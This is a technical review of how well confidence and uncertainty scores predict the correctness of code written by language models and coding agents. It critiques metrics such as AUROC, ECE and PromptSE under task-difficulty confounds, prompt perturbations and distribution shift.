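Instruction tuning trains a model further on examples of requests and good responses. Rathnasuriya and Yang used MBPP+ to compare versions of OpenCoder and DeepSeek-Coder before and after this training. Both models' confidence in failing programs increased. In OpenCoder, the average token probability of failing programs rose from 0.869 to 0.922, and their average entropy roughly halved.

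Discrimination followed a different pattern. With tuning, OpenCoder's AUROC went from 0.523 to 0.509, but the 95% interval for the change (−0.091 to 0.065) includes zero. DeepSeek-Coder's rose from 0.439 to 0.565, with an interval for the change of 0.045 to 0.209. Before tuning, its failing programs tended to have higher confidence than its passing ones, and tuning reversed that. Confidence on failing code can therefore rise while discrimination improves, though an AUROC of 0.565 is still weak.

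The study also tested two ways to work around overconfidence. The first was to draw up to 50 programs per task on MBPP+. CodeLlama left about 90 tasks unsolved, and the other models each left between 45 and 57. When one of the programs did pass, someone still had to identify it. The second was to tell models to write "I don't know" unless they were more than 95% sure, which was no more reliable. OpenCoder, for example, was asked for a program to test whether a number is the difference of two squares and wrote one that tested for a sum.

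These results apply to small models writing short Python programs, and better scores exist. Functional entropy did better on Python programs from the stronger commercial models that Bouchard and colleagues tested. *Code Is More Than Text* took a weighted average of three scores, based on top-five token entropy, tests written by the model, and a comparison of pseudo-code (an outline of the program's steps). The average reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80 over four benchmarks, depending on the model. For Qwen3-14B, it was 0.07 higher than the best single score.

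### Does the score detect bad programs or hard tasks?

Most studies pool programs from many tasks, so even an AUROC of 0.80 may mostly reflect differences in task difficulty. The same may be true of results from probes that read hidden states. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two tasks from the Django software project. A coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands over many steps, attempted each task ten times. It succeeded nine times on one task and once on the other.

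Suppose a predictor gives every attempt at the easy task a 90% chance of success and every attempt at the hard one 10%. Its AUROC is 0.90 over all 20 attempts but 0.50 within either task, because all ten attempts at a task have the same score. On a full benchmark, more than 99.93% of the pairs used to compute AUROC compared attempts at different tasks or by different models. A predictor that used only each model's failure rate on each task reached an AUROC of 0.945.

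The right comparison depends on the decision being made. Someone choosing which tasks to give to a model needs to recognise hard ones, while someone choosing between two programs for the same task needs a score that distinguishes them. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that monitors using the early part of an agent's attempt had a within-task AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55. Stopping attempts early saved enough computing to be worthwhile only when this AUROC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

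Grouping tasks by difficulty removes part of this effect. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports results for LiveCodeBench overall and by difficulty level. For one of its commercial models, the best score had an AUROC of 0.844 over all tasks, but 0.801 for easy tasks, 0.753 for medium and 0.831 for hard. Tasks within a level still vary in difficulty, so the per-level figures may also overstate how well the score separates correct from incorrect programs for a single task.

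### Security tests and a calibration error of zero

*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* uses four confidence scores, one of which looks nearly perfect for the same reason. The study sampled 20 programs for each of 100 tasks at six temperatures, using GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next. The nearly perfect score is the share of a task's 20 programs that passed the security check, and all 20 programs receive the same score.

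The ECE was necessarily 0.00 at every temperature because the confidence was the pass rate. The Brier score was at most 0.03, which gives a skill of about 0.7 for GPT-4o-mini at temperature 1, where 12% of the programs were secure. But this confidence can't distinguish a secure program from an insecure one for the same task. It also can't predict the test results, because it is calculated from them.

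Asking the model for its confidence gives each program its own score, but the scores were much too high. GPT-4o-mini's ECE for security was 0.46 to 0.48, and about 34% of its programs were insecure despite a stated confidence of at least 80%. These results make the models look more overconfident about security than they were, because the models were asked how likely the code was to be secure assuming that it worked, while the study counted code that didn't work as insecure.

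In a separate comparison, the models' confidence that their code would work was even further off than their confidence that it was secure. GPT-4o-mini's ECE was 0.55 to 0.59 for functionality and 0.40 to 0.43 for security, while Qwen3-Coder-Next's was about 0.77 and 0.25. ECE for security was also higher on realistic projects, averaging 0.70 to 0.73 when the models had to repair known vulnerabilities in existing software, compared with 0.16 to 0.41 on the self-contained tasks.

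### Confidence in predictions about code

Models may also state how confident they are when they predict what existing code will do. *Open the Oyster* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of confidence on CruxEval and on REval, a benchmark that asks about intermediate steps, such as which line runs next. On predicting outputs in CruxEval, the Brier score was 0.017 for DeepSeek's reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before answering, and 0.257 for its ordinary chat model. The gap was smaller on predicting the next line, where the scores were 0.232 and 0.326. A model can get a lower Brier score just by answering more questions correctly, so the gap isn't purely a difference in how well confidence tracks correctness.

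Two of the study's other measures have familiar names but unusual definitions. One is ECE, which the study defines as the average absolute difference between confidence and outcome, without bins. A model that reports 70% confidence every time and is right 70% of the time has an ordinary ECE of 0, but it scores 0.42 under this definition. If it always reported 100%, its score would improve to 0.30, so the measure can reward overconfidence.

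The study's "Performance Score" resembles skill but calculates its reference from average confidence instead of accuracy. If a model's confidence is always 99% and it is right 90% of the time, its Brier score is 0.098. The ordinary reference is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which gives a skill of −0.09. Using average confidence shrinks the reference to 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 and lowers the result to −8.9. Scores such as GPT-3.5's −13.6 on one task therefore exaggerate how much worse its confidence was than the accuracy-based reference.

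Evidence from outside programming also favours reasoning models. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) compared six of them with their non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

### Coding agents that expect to succeed

Agents working on real software projects are also overconfident, even when built on strong models. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that were at or near the frontier when the study began. Each model attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which ask for substantial changes to existing projects. A second agent running on the same model then examined each finished change and estimated the probability that it was correct. This second agent could read the project's files but not run the tests.

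With GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73% and the success rate was 35%. With Gemini 3 Pro, they were 77% and 22%, and with Claude Opus 4.5, 61% and 27%. Stronger models have since replaced all three, and these results don't show whether the gap has narrowed.

The researchers also asked for estimates before the work began and tried a reviewer with instructions to look for bugs. They combined the estimates made before the work with the ordinary reviewer's by taking the average, the lower or the higher of the two. The table gives results for GPT-5.2-Codex, with skill calculated from its published Brier scores and 35% success rate.

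| Estimate | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| Ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.40 | −0.76 |
| Review that looks for bugs | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.31 | −0.36 |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.35 | −0.54 |
| Lower | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.32 | −0.41 |
| Higher | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.41 | −0.80 |

The best method by AUROC is the worst by ECE, and vice versa. With only 100 tasks, the AUROC differences could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval for the ordinary review runs from 0.46 to 0.70, which includes 0.5, the value for random guessing. The negative skill scores are clearer, and they mean that always predicting 35% would have beaten every method in the table.

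Calibration can improve without better discrimination. The review that looked for bugs lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by 11 percentage points for successful changes and 12 for unsuccessful ones, which brought them closer to the true success rate but left their ranking about the same. Platt scaling of the ordinary review's estimates gave much better calibration, with an ECE of 0.01, but their AUROC of 0.58 means they contain little information about which changes succeed.

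With Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, estimates fell by 16 points for unsuccessful changes and 8 for successful ones, and AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. In one task, a plausible one-line fix added a field to a list but failed. The ordinary reviewer gave it 85%, while the reviewer looking for bugs noticed that later code would still drop the field and gave it 25%.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' stated confidence was too high to read as a probability without rescaling, though it was useful for ranking. The paper attributes the overconfidence to agents' tendency to justify an action they have already committed to rather than criticise it.

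Records of earlier attempts may be more informative than the agent's own opinion. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) used such records to estimate confidence on SWE-bench Verified, another set of tasks from real projects. AUROC was 0.775 to 0.846 across four models, compared with 0.595 to 0.806 for a classifier trained on features of the finished change, such as its size. Past results on similar tasks suggest how hard a task is, so this method may be better at identifying tasks that an agent will fail than at choosing between two attempts at the same task.

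## What happens to confidence and correctness when prompts are perturbed

A change to a prompt can noticeably lower a model's confidence, the correctness of its code, both, or neither. If only confidence falls, the model produces more correct code with low confidence. Users get more failures without any warning if only correctness falls.

Direct evidence would come from an experiment that has a model write programs from both the original and the altered prompt, and records confidence and test results for each. The experiments in this section that change only the wording all omit part of this. Experiments with emotional and personality-based rewordings, covered in the next section, come closer. In this section, the best evidence from generated programs comes from experiments that make a larger change by asking for the same program in another programming language.

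| Confidence | Correctness | Evidence from generated programs | Evidence from related tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | Inferred from small changes in pass rates | In question answering, most scores barely move if the answer keeps its meaning |
| Falls | Holds | Qwen3-Coder writing Java instead of Python | GPT-3.5's correct answers about code with hidden characters |
| Holds | Falls | gpt-oss writing Java instead of Python | Models preferring familiar code after a change has made it wrong |
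| Falls | Falls | Qwen3-Coder writing C++ instead of Python | Unclear, because the hidden-character study doesn't report confidence in wrong answers |

### The same problem in another language

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two open-weight models write up to ten solutions per problem in Python, C++ and Java. Each model then read its own solutions one at a time and answered "Yes" or "No" to whether each was correct. The researchers ran the tests separately. The study was about predicting correctness, but its totals also show how the models' answers changed with the programming language. The last two columns of the table follow from those totals by algebra.

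| Model | Language | Programs that passed | Programs the model accepted | Passing programs accepted | Failing programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Python | 41.7% | 44.1% | 72% | 24% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | C++ | 24.0% | 32.5% | 53% | 26% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Java | 37.5% | 31.2% | 49% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Python | 76.8% | 37.6% | 43% | 19% |
| gpt-oss-20b | C++ | 68.4% | 35.1% | 40% | 25% |
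| gpt-oss-20b | Java | 59.8% | 38.6% | 51% | 20% |

When Qwen3-Coder wrote Java instead of Python, its pass rate fell by 4 percentage points, but its acceptance rate fell by 13. It accepted 72% of its working Python programs and 49% of its working Java programs. In C++, both rates fell by more than 10 points. When gpt-oss wrote Java instead of Python, its pass rate fell by 17 points, but its acceptance rate rose by 1.

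That doesn't make gpt-oss overconfident, because it rejected more than half of its working Python programs. Its acceptance rate was therefore closer to the actual share of working programs in Java, where fewer programs worked. The model normally writes out its reasoning before answering, but the researchers made it answer immediately, which reduced its accuracy somewhat. A yes-or-no verdict is also a coarse measure of confidence, and average token probability might have changed differently.

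### Characters that people can't see

In *What You See Is Not Always What You Get*, Wen, Zhu and Chen (2024) measured confidence and correctness on the same altered inputs, but the task was to understand code and the models are now obsolete. They gave two versions of GPT-3.5 and one of GPT-4o the description of a programming exercise and a JavaScript solution, and asked whether the solution matched the description. The model had to answer "Yes" or "No", and its confidence was the probability of that token.

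The researchers then altered the code in four ways that don't show on the screen:

- zero-width characters between the visible ones
- text stored backwards, with a marker that makes it display forwards
- extra letters, each followed by a backspace
- replacement characters that look identical to the originals

The alterations affected between 20% and 100% of the code, or of the replaceable characters for the last method. All three models were right about every unaltered snippet, but the correct answer was always "Yes", so a model that always answered "Yes" would also have scored perfectly. On altered code, GPT-4o was right 51 times out of 6,000.

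The published confidence figures fall steeply as well, but they partly repeat the correctness figures. Each wrong answer counts as −100, however confident the model was. If C is the average confidence on unaltered code, a the share of correct answers and m the average confidence in those correct answers, then

reported confidence = C + a × (m − C) − 100 × (1 − a)

With backspaces inserted in 20% of the code, the older GPT-3.5 answered 60.33% correctly and had a reported confidence of 41.84, compared with 95.45 on unaltered code. Solving for m gives 72%. The table shows the same calculation for other alterations.

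| Alteration | Share altered | Correct answers | Reported confidence | Confidence in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 95–96 | 95–96% |
| Lookalikes | 20% | 87% | 78 | 90% |
| Lookalikes | 100% | 68% | 54 | 82% |
| Zero-width characters | 20% | 66% | 52 | 81% |
| Zero-width characters | 100% | 48% | 30 | 66% |
| Backspaces | 20% | 60% | 42 | 72% |
| Backspaces | 100% | 15% | 2 | 36% |

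GPT-3.5 was less confident even when it was still right, a low-confidence success. The final 36% comes from only 46 answers. It is also oddly low for the chosen answer to a two-option question, so the model may have assigned some probability to other tokens.

We can't recover confidence in the wrong answers from these figures. For GPT-4o, the reported values of about −18 come almost entirely from subtracting 100 for nearly every answer, so they don't show whether it answered "No" with low confidence or near certainty.

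Whether "No" was wrong is also debatable. The code looks unchanged to a person, but the hidden characters would probably stop many of the snippets from running. Wen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o rejected the code because it detected these characters, and if so, its answers were sensible.

### Entropy under equivalent instructions

A system prompt is a set of general instructions that a developer gives a model before any particular request. In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) wrote several system prompts with the same intent and used each to generate one program per HumanEval task. They calculated the average entropy of each program's tokens, then the mean and variance of those averages across the prompts. They used logistic regression to predict the chance of failure from the mean and variance.

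For Llama-3.2-3B, this prediction had a correlation of −0.63 with correctness, compared with −0.42 for average entropy alone. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the correlations were −0.48 and −0.23. But for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, the more elaborate prediction was useless, with a correlation of 0.02, compared with −0.22 for average entropy.

These results don't show whether rewording lowered confidence, or whether the code stayed as correct when confidence fell. The team sampled one program per prompt at temperature 0.9, so the programs and their entropies would have differed even if the prompts had been identical. The team also doesn't report a pass rate for each prompt. The improvement for the first two models could come from the different wordings, from averaging over several programs, or from fitting the regression to test results.

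The study also gives indirect evidence that small models write working programs while showing signs of uncertainty, even when the prompt isn't reworded. A probe estimated uncertainty from each program's hidden states, and the model made up to five attempts until the estimate was low enough. Retrying this way lowered pass@1 for all three models on HumanEval, by 3 to 10 percentage points, and for two of the three on BigCodeBench.

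The overall pass rate fell, so retrying must have replaced some working programs with broken ones. The HumanEval comparison used only 31 problems, so the losses there amount to one to three programs. When the model instead retried until a program passed the tests, pass@1 rose in every case.

### Swapped function names

Confidence can be most misleading when a small change to the prompt alters the right answer but the model responds as if nothing had changed. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested this in 2023 by swapping the names of two built-in Python functions. For `count_distinct_characters`, the prompt could begin with `len, set = set, len`. The usual `len(set(string.lower()))` would then crash, and the correct code for the same description would be `set(len(string.lower()))`.

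The 1,000 functions came from 559 GitHub repositories, and each had a written description and used at least two built-in functions. Software randomly picked two of those built-ins to swap and made a copy of the function's body corrected for the swap. A model counted as right if it gave the corrected body a higher likelihood than the original.

Accuracy was zero for every model scored this way. Larger models generally did worse in the GPT-3 and OPT families, and the correlation between log model size and log loss was 0.97 for GPT-3 and 0.94 for OPT. Training on code didn't remove the problem. CodeGen models showed little change with size, and the versions with extra Python training did worse than the ones they started from. The larger of two Codex models did better than the smaller, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

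Chat models didn't supply the likelihoods of given texts, so the researchers showed them both versions and asked which was correct. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose correctly in fewer than 4% of cases, and two early Claude models in 10% to 18%, whereas guessing would have been right about half the time. Results so far below chance mean that the models favored the familiar code even when they were shown the correct alternative.

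The experiment had the models score two fixed programs, not write their own, so it doesn't give a pass rate. It also didn't score the original body without the swap line, so although the models scored the wrong code clearly higher after the change, their confidence in it may have fallen from a higher starting point.

A more recent benchmark, *CTE-Bench* (2026), has models predict how a software service will respond after its source code is edited. When a DeepSeek model wrongly predicted a step that the edit affected, its answer matched the unedited code's response 34.3% of the time. For a Kimi model, the figure was 28.4%. Newer models therefore still sometimes answer as if the code had not changed, although most of their errors are of other kinds. The comparison measures only correctness, not the models' confidence in the outdated answers.

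*CTE-Bench* requires researchers to report results for affected and unaffected steps together, because a model that ignores every edit would still do well on the unaffected steps. Stable confidence needs the same check, because a model's confidence can also stay stable when it ignores a change that matters.

### When the reasoning takes a different path

A perturbation can change how a model reasons about a task before it writes any code. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility*, studied this with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out intermediate steps first, in this case as a short pseudocode outline. The tasks were 210 difficult Python problems from the MHPP benchmark and 298 from BigCodeBench. The team altered only the written descriptions and left the function names and inputs unchanged.

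In one example, changing the case of some letters in the prompt changed Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's reasoning a lot, but not whether its code was correct. The model had to schedule tasks with different start times, choosing the shortest whenever several were waiting. Given the original prompt, it planned to put all the tasks in a queue ordered by length. Given the altered prompt, it planned to simulate the passage of time and choose among the tasks whose start times had arrived. The second plan is better, but neither program works as published. The first ignores start times, and the second never removes a finished task, so it runs forever.

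The table gives the average size of the relative change in pass rate for each kind of perturbation, with and without written reasoning.

| Perturbation | Example | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random capitals | `iNpUt` | 9.7% | 12.7% |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | `fucntion` | 15.8% | 16.7% |
| Letters replaced | `numver` | 14.5% | 19.7% |
| Synonym added | "sort and arrange" | 12.5% | 8.0% |
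| Synonym substituted | "find" to "locate" | 16.3% | 6.4–8.0% |
| Inflection changed | "returns" to "returned" | 10.1% | 22.1% |
| Translated and translated back | | 10.3% | 6.4% |

The published value for substituted synonyms with reasoning is a misprint, so the range is inferred from its position in the paper's ranking. Reasoning seems to help with some perturbations and hurt with others, but the averages count a rise in the pass rate the same as a fall. Many of the pass rates were also low, so sampling noise could explain part of the averages. For example, DeepSeek-Coder solved 7.4% of the BigCodeBench sample without reasoning, or about 22 tasks, so two tasks more or fewer would be a relative change of 9%.

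Adding to a prompt can also improve correctness. One version of the instructions warned of typing errors and unusual wording, even when the description had none. On the unaltered MHPP tasks, this warning raised Qwen2.5-Coder's pass@1 without reasoning from 26.2% to 32.4%, a gain of 13 tasks.

The team also tested whether a model's uncertainty early in its output predicts failure. They measured entropy over the first 30% to 40% of the tokens, and the probability gap between the two most likely tokens. Here, an AUROC above 0.5 means the model tended to be more uncertain early in programs that failed.

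| Model | AUROC for entropy | AUROC for probability gap | Correlation of entropy with failure | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.43 | 0.46 | −0.08 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.48 | 0.48 | −0.04 | 0.45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.19 | 0.07 |

The paper's text gives an AUROC of about 0.55 to 0.60, which differs from the values in its table. Part of the difference arises because the paper treats a value below 0.5 as a score pointing the wrong way and reverses it. Reversing the table's values gives 0.52 to 0.57, which still doesn't match the range in the text.

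The reversal also hides the direction of the result. In the table, failing programs began with slightly *lower* entropy than passing ones, so the models were slightly more confident early in the programs that failed. None of the correlations is statistically significant, so the safest reading is that early uncertainty was close to useless. A useless score's AUROC will sometimes fall below 0.5 by chance, and reversing it after seeing the results makes the score look a little informative.

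Combining several early measurements in a logistic regression raised the AUROC to between 0.66 and 0.69. The combination may contain some information that single measurements lack, but it still ranks many failing programs above passing ones.

Liu and colleagues also looked for the first sharp rise in uncertainty and measured its distance from structural points in the output, such as the start of the code. None of the seven perturbations moved this rise by a statistically significant amount, though that doesn't prove its position stayed the same. The result also doesn't show whether the models became more uncertain overall.

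### Does confidence respond to the answer?

A confidence score can stay stable across rewordings simply because it does not depend on the answer. Xia and colleagues, who studied question answering, use a simulation to show that the usual measures can fail to detect this.

The simulation has 100,000 questions with ten answers each. Each question has its own probability of a correct answer, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. One simulated score equals this probability, so all ten answers to a question get the same confidence. The score has almost no calibration error and an AUROC of 0.83, but it cannot be used to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

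The AUROC is high because correct answers come more often from easy questions. If p is a question's chance of a correct answer, the density of p is 2p among correct answers and 2(1 − p) among wrong ones. The chance that a random correct answer has the higher p is then

AUROC = ∫₀¹ 2p × [1 − (1 − p)²] dp = 5/6

or about 0.83.

Xia and colleagues therefore measure three further properties:

- **Robustness** is 1 minus the average standard deviation of confidence across ten versions of the instructions.
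- **Stability** is the same calculation for answers with the same meaning, sampled from a single prompt.
- **Sensitivity** compares confidence gaps between answers that differ in meaning with gaps between answers that don't. A value near 0 means that the score hardly responds to meaning.

The study tested 11 language models on four sets of factual questions. The table gives averages on SciQ, a set of science questions, for five of the ten scores and for one score after rescaling.

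| Score | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| Sequence likelihood after Platt scaling | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| P(True) | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.68 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Probe at the end of the answer | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.21 |

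Like the simulated score, the probe at the end of the question is perfectly stable and does not change with the answer. The probe at the end of the answer has the highest sensitivity and AUROC in the table but the lowest robustness. Stated confidence hardly changes with the prompt or the answer, so its robustness makes it look more useful than it is.

Robustness and sensitivity depend on how widely a score's values are spread. Platt scaling raised the robustness of sequence likelihood from 0.94 to 0.99 and cut its sensitivity from 0.17 to 0.04, but AUROC stayed the same because the rescaling mostly moved the values closer together. Robustness also has a narrow range. It can't fall below 0.5, because confidence lies between 0 and 1 and its standard deviation therefore can't exceed 0.5.

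A robustness of 0.94 means a typical variation of 0.06. Whether that is small depends on the gap between the scores of right and wrong outputs. For CodeLlama's average token probability on HumanEval+, that gap was only 0.006, so a variation of a few hundredths could matter for code, although average token probability is on a different scale from the likelihood of a short answer.

The experiment also keeps only the meaning of the answer constant, not its wording, although the paper describes the response as constant. Each model writes a new answer for every prompt, and the experiment counts only the answers that GPT-4o judges to mean the same as the one from the first prompt. "Paris" and "It's Paris" could both count, although they have different likelihoods. Some of the measured variation in confidence may therefore come from the wording of the answers, not from the new instructions.

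Excluding answers whose meaning changed also excludes the cases where rewording affected the answer most. If an answer changed in meaning under all nine other prompts, only one confidence value would remain, the standard deviation would be 0, and the question would count as perfectly robust. The rewordings were also mild, such as "provide an answer to the question" instead of "answer the question", and the question itself never changed.

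For code, researchers could avoid the first problem by scoring one saved program under every prompt. They could report newly generated programs separately, with their test results, to show how the output changes.

### Unfamiliar code

Some studies test confidence under distribution shift, where the code differs from a model's or a predictor's training examples. Such a shift usually changes more than a rewording does. *Uncertainty Awareness of Large Language Models Under Code Distribution Shifts* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested CodeLlama-7B on Java code from later dates, other projects and other authors. Each kind of shift had three test sets, progressively further from the training code. The model filled in a missing token or suggested a function name, but didn't write whole programs.

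Accuracy fell in every case, as measured by F1 (the overlap between predicted and actual parts of words). For missing tokens, it dropped from 71.9% to 67.5% on the latest code and from 73.7% to 71.4% on code by the least similar author. Naming accuracy dropped more on code by new authors, from 50.9% to 44.5%. This makes sense if authors follow the same grammar but name things differently.

Confidence generally became less useful for finding errors as the shift grew. Averaging several separately trained models kept error detection relatively robust, but took about 50 times as long as using one model. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a fitted number, reduced the calibration error but couldn't recover the lost accuracy because it doesn't change any predictions.

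Campos and colleagues tested newer models on whole programs. The first score in the table is the probability a model assigns to "Yes" when judging its own program. The second comes from a probe trained on hidden states from the same judgement. Each cell gives the score's AUROC for predicting whether the program passes.

| Model | Score | Same language as training | Different language |
|---|---|---|---|
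| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Probability of "Yes" | 0.759 | 0.755 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Probe | 0.878 | 0.790 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Probability of "Yes" | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Probe | 0.859 | 0.693 |

The apparent robustness of the probability of "Yes" follows from the design. The probability of "Yes" needs no training apart from choosing a temperature, and both columns average over test programs in the same three languages. More informatively, the probes lost most or all of their advantage when the language changed. For the probability of "Yes", the kind of task mattered much more than the language. With Qwen3-Coder, its AUROC was 0.815 on LiveCodeBench and about 0.65 on BigCodeBench.

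The researchers also tried to make probes less dependent on their training data. To find the part of the hidden state that controlled the "Yes" or "No", they copied parts of it from one judgement into another. A probe restricted to the part they found was better than the full probe at predicting whether Qwen3-Coder's verdicts were right in a new language (AUROC 0.728 versus 0.668). With gpt-oss, it did slightly worse (0.646 versus 0.668).

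After the change of language, the scores' remaining ability to predict correctness came mostly from information about the problem. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, the AUROC for predicting program correctness fell to between 0.58 and 0.64 for every score and both models, so the scores are weak guides for choosing among several solutions.

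## Scores that merge confidence with correctness

Some researchers measure confidence and correctness for every wording of a prompt, then combine the two into one score. *Prompt Stability in Code LLMs* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the main attempt to do this for code, PromptSE (Prompt Sensitivity Evaluation). The researchers had 14 models write programs from original and emotionally worded versions of the same prompts, and recorded likelihoods and test results. This experiment is close to one that would show directly how confidence and correctness each change with the wording, but its main results are for the merged score.

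### How PromptSE works

A DeepSeek model rewrote the 164 HumanEval descriptions to suggest a programmer's mood or personality, such as stressed, tired or confident. Function names, inputs and imports stayed the same. The model produced 30 versions of each description at each of three distances (0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, from light to heavy rewriting), or 14,760 altered prompts in total. The tested models came from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families and had 1.5 to 34 billion parameters. Each wrote 16 programs per prompt at temperature 0.2.

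The score for one prompt is called SoftExec. If program i has log-likelihood ℓ_i, and r_i is 1 when it passes and 0 when it fails, then

w_i = e^(ℓ_i) / Σ e^(ℓ_j)

SoftExec = Σ w_i × r_i

The weights w_i add up to 1, so SoftExec is a pass rate in which likelier programs count for more. Elasticity measures how little the score moves when the wording changes:

elasticity = 1 − average of |SoftExec(original) − SoftExec(variant)|

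where the average runs over all the variants of a prompt at one distance. If the original `count_distinct_characters` prompt has a SoftExec of 0.9 and two variants have 0.8 and 0.4, the changes are 0.1 and 0.5, and elasticity is 0.7. AUC-E, the area under the curve of elasticity, combines the three distances:

AUC-E = [E(0.1) + 4 × E(0.2) + E(0.3)] / 9

where E(d) is the elasticity at distance d, averaged over all tasks. For models that don't reveal their probabilities, a simpler version called PromptSELight uses plain pass rates.

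Ma and colleagues argue that pass rates alone miss part of a model's behaviour, because a correct program counts the same whether the model assigned it a high or low probability. A continuous score can reflect that difference, and a single number makes models easy to compare. Ma and colleagues recommend reporting AUC-E alongside pass rates.

*POSIX* makes a related case against relying on accuracy, which can't distinguish a model that repeats one wrong answer under every wording from one that gives a different wrong answer each time. SoftExec can't distinguish them either, since it is 0 in both cases.

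### What SoftExec can't show

The weights depend only on how likely the 16 programs are relative to one another. If a new wording makes every program 100 times less likely, the weights stay the same.

| Programs that pass | Likelihood of each passing program relative to each failing one | Pass rate | SoftExec |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | No failing programs | 100% | 1 |
| 16 of 16, all 100 times less likely | No failing programs | 100% | 1 |
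| 8 of 16 | 9 times as likely | 50% | 0.90 |
| 8 of 16 | One-ninth as likely | 50% | 0.10 |
| 12 of 16 | Equally likely | 75% | 0.75 |
| 4 of 16 | 9 times as likely | 25% | 0.75 |

When all the programs pass, SoftExec is 1 however low their likelihoods are, so it can't show a drop in confidence if the programs stay correct. *POSIX* would detect the drop because it compares the likelihood of a saved response under different prompts. If a 20-token program becomes 100 times less likely, its log-likelihood changes by ln 100 / 20 = 0.23 per token.

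SoftExec can drop from 0.90 to 0.10 while the pass rate remains at 50%. It can also stay at 0.75 when the pass rate falls from 75% to 25%. Someone who sees only the score can't tell whether confidence, correctness or both have changed.

Weighting by likelihood also counts probability twice. At temperature 1, likelier programs already turn up more often among the samples, so the plain pass rate estimates the model's chance of success. Suppose ten different correct programs each have a probability of 0.06 and a single wrong program has 0.40. The chance of a correct program is 0.60, but over many samples SoftExec would approach

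10 × 0.06² / (10 × 0.06² + 0.40²) = 0.18

A rewording that spreads probability over more correct programs would therefore look like a loss of correctness. The numbers would differ at PromptSE's temperature of 0.2, but the double counting remains.

### Totals or averages per token

How much the weights matter depends on whether the log-likelihoods are totals or averages per token. Ma and colleagues call them "sequence level", which suggests totals. If one 50-token program has a probability of 0.96 for every token and another has 0.90, totals give them weights of 0.96 and 0.04, while averages give 0.52 and 0.48. With totals, one program can dominate the score and short programs have an advantage, whereas averages make SoftExec almost the same as the pass rate.

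Earlier work suggests that total log-probability is a worse score than average log-probability. In the Codex study, Chen and colleagues found that picking the program with the highest total could do slightly worse than picking at random, whereas picking the one with the highest average did better than random. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) had a model solve maths problems several times and vote on the answer. Weighting the votes by total likelihood gave 59.9% accuracy, compared with 74.1% for length-corrected weights and 74.4% for unweighted votes. The length-corrected weights made little difference because they were similar to one another.

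Agreement in behaviour may be a better source of confidence than sequence probability. For SQL queries from five models, Bouchard and colleagues report Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.40 to 0.69 for a sequence-probability score and 0.15 to 0.30 for the share of extra samples that behaved like the main answer. Part of that gap reflects the scale of the probabilities, which wouldn't affect a comparison among programs for one prompt.

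### The most stable model almost always fails

A model that fails every test under every wording has a SoftExec of 0 throughout, so its elasticity is 1. A model that always passes gets the same elasticity.

Qwen-1.5B had the highest AUC-E, 0.646, and almost certainly the lowest pass@1. Ma and colleagues report that pass@1 ranged from 0.029 to 0.820 without naming the lowest-scoring model. However, they say that the smallest size group combined low pass@1 with small changes, and Qwen-1.5B is the only model in that group.

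In their chart of calibration errors, each model's error with neutral wording seems to be approximately its pass rate. The error is 0.029 for Qwen-1.5B, which matches the lowest pass@1, and 0.818 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has the highest pass@1 (0.820). Calibration error is close to the pass rate when every program has a confidence near 0, and the likelihood of a whole program is usually near 0.

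The table uses those inferred pass rates. The last column divides the loss in SoftExec by the pass rate, assuming that the two were about equal for the original prompts. This is a rough counterpart of relative degradation, which *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* applies to pass@1.

| Model | Approximate pass rate | Change in SoftExec at distance 0.1 | Elasticity at distance 0.1 | Share of success lost |
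|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.03 | −0.026 | 0.97 | 90% |
| Qwen-32B | 0.30 | −0.282 | 0.71 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.82 | −0.307 | 0.58 | 37% |
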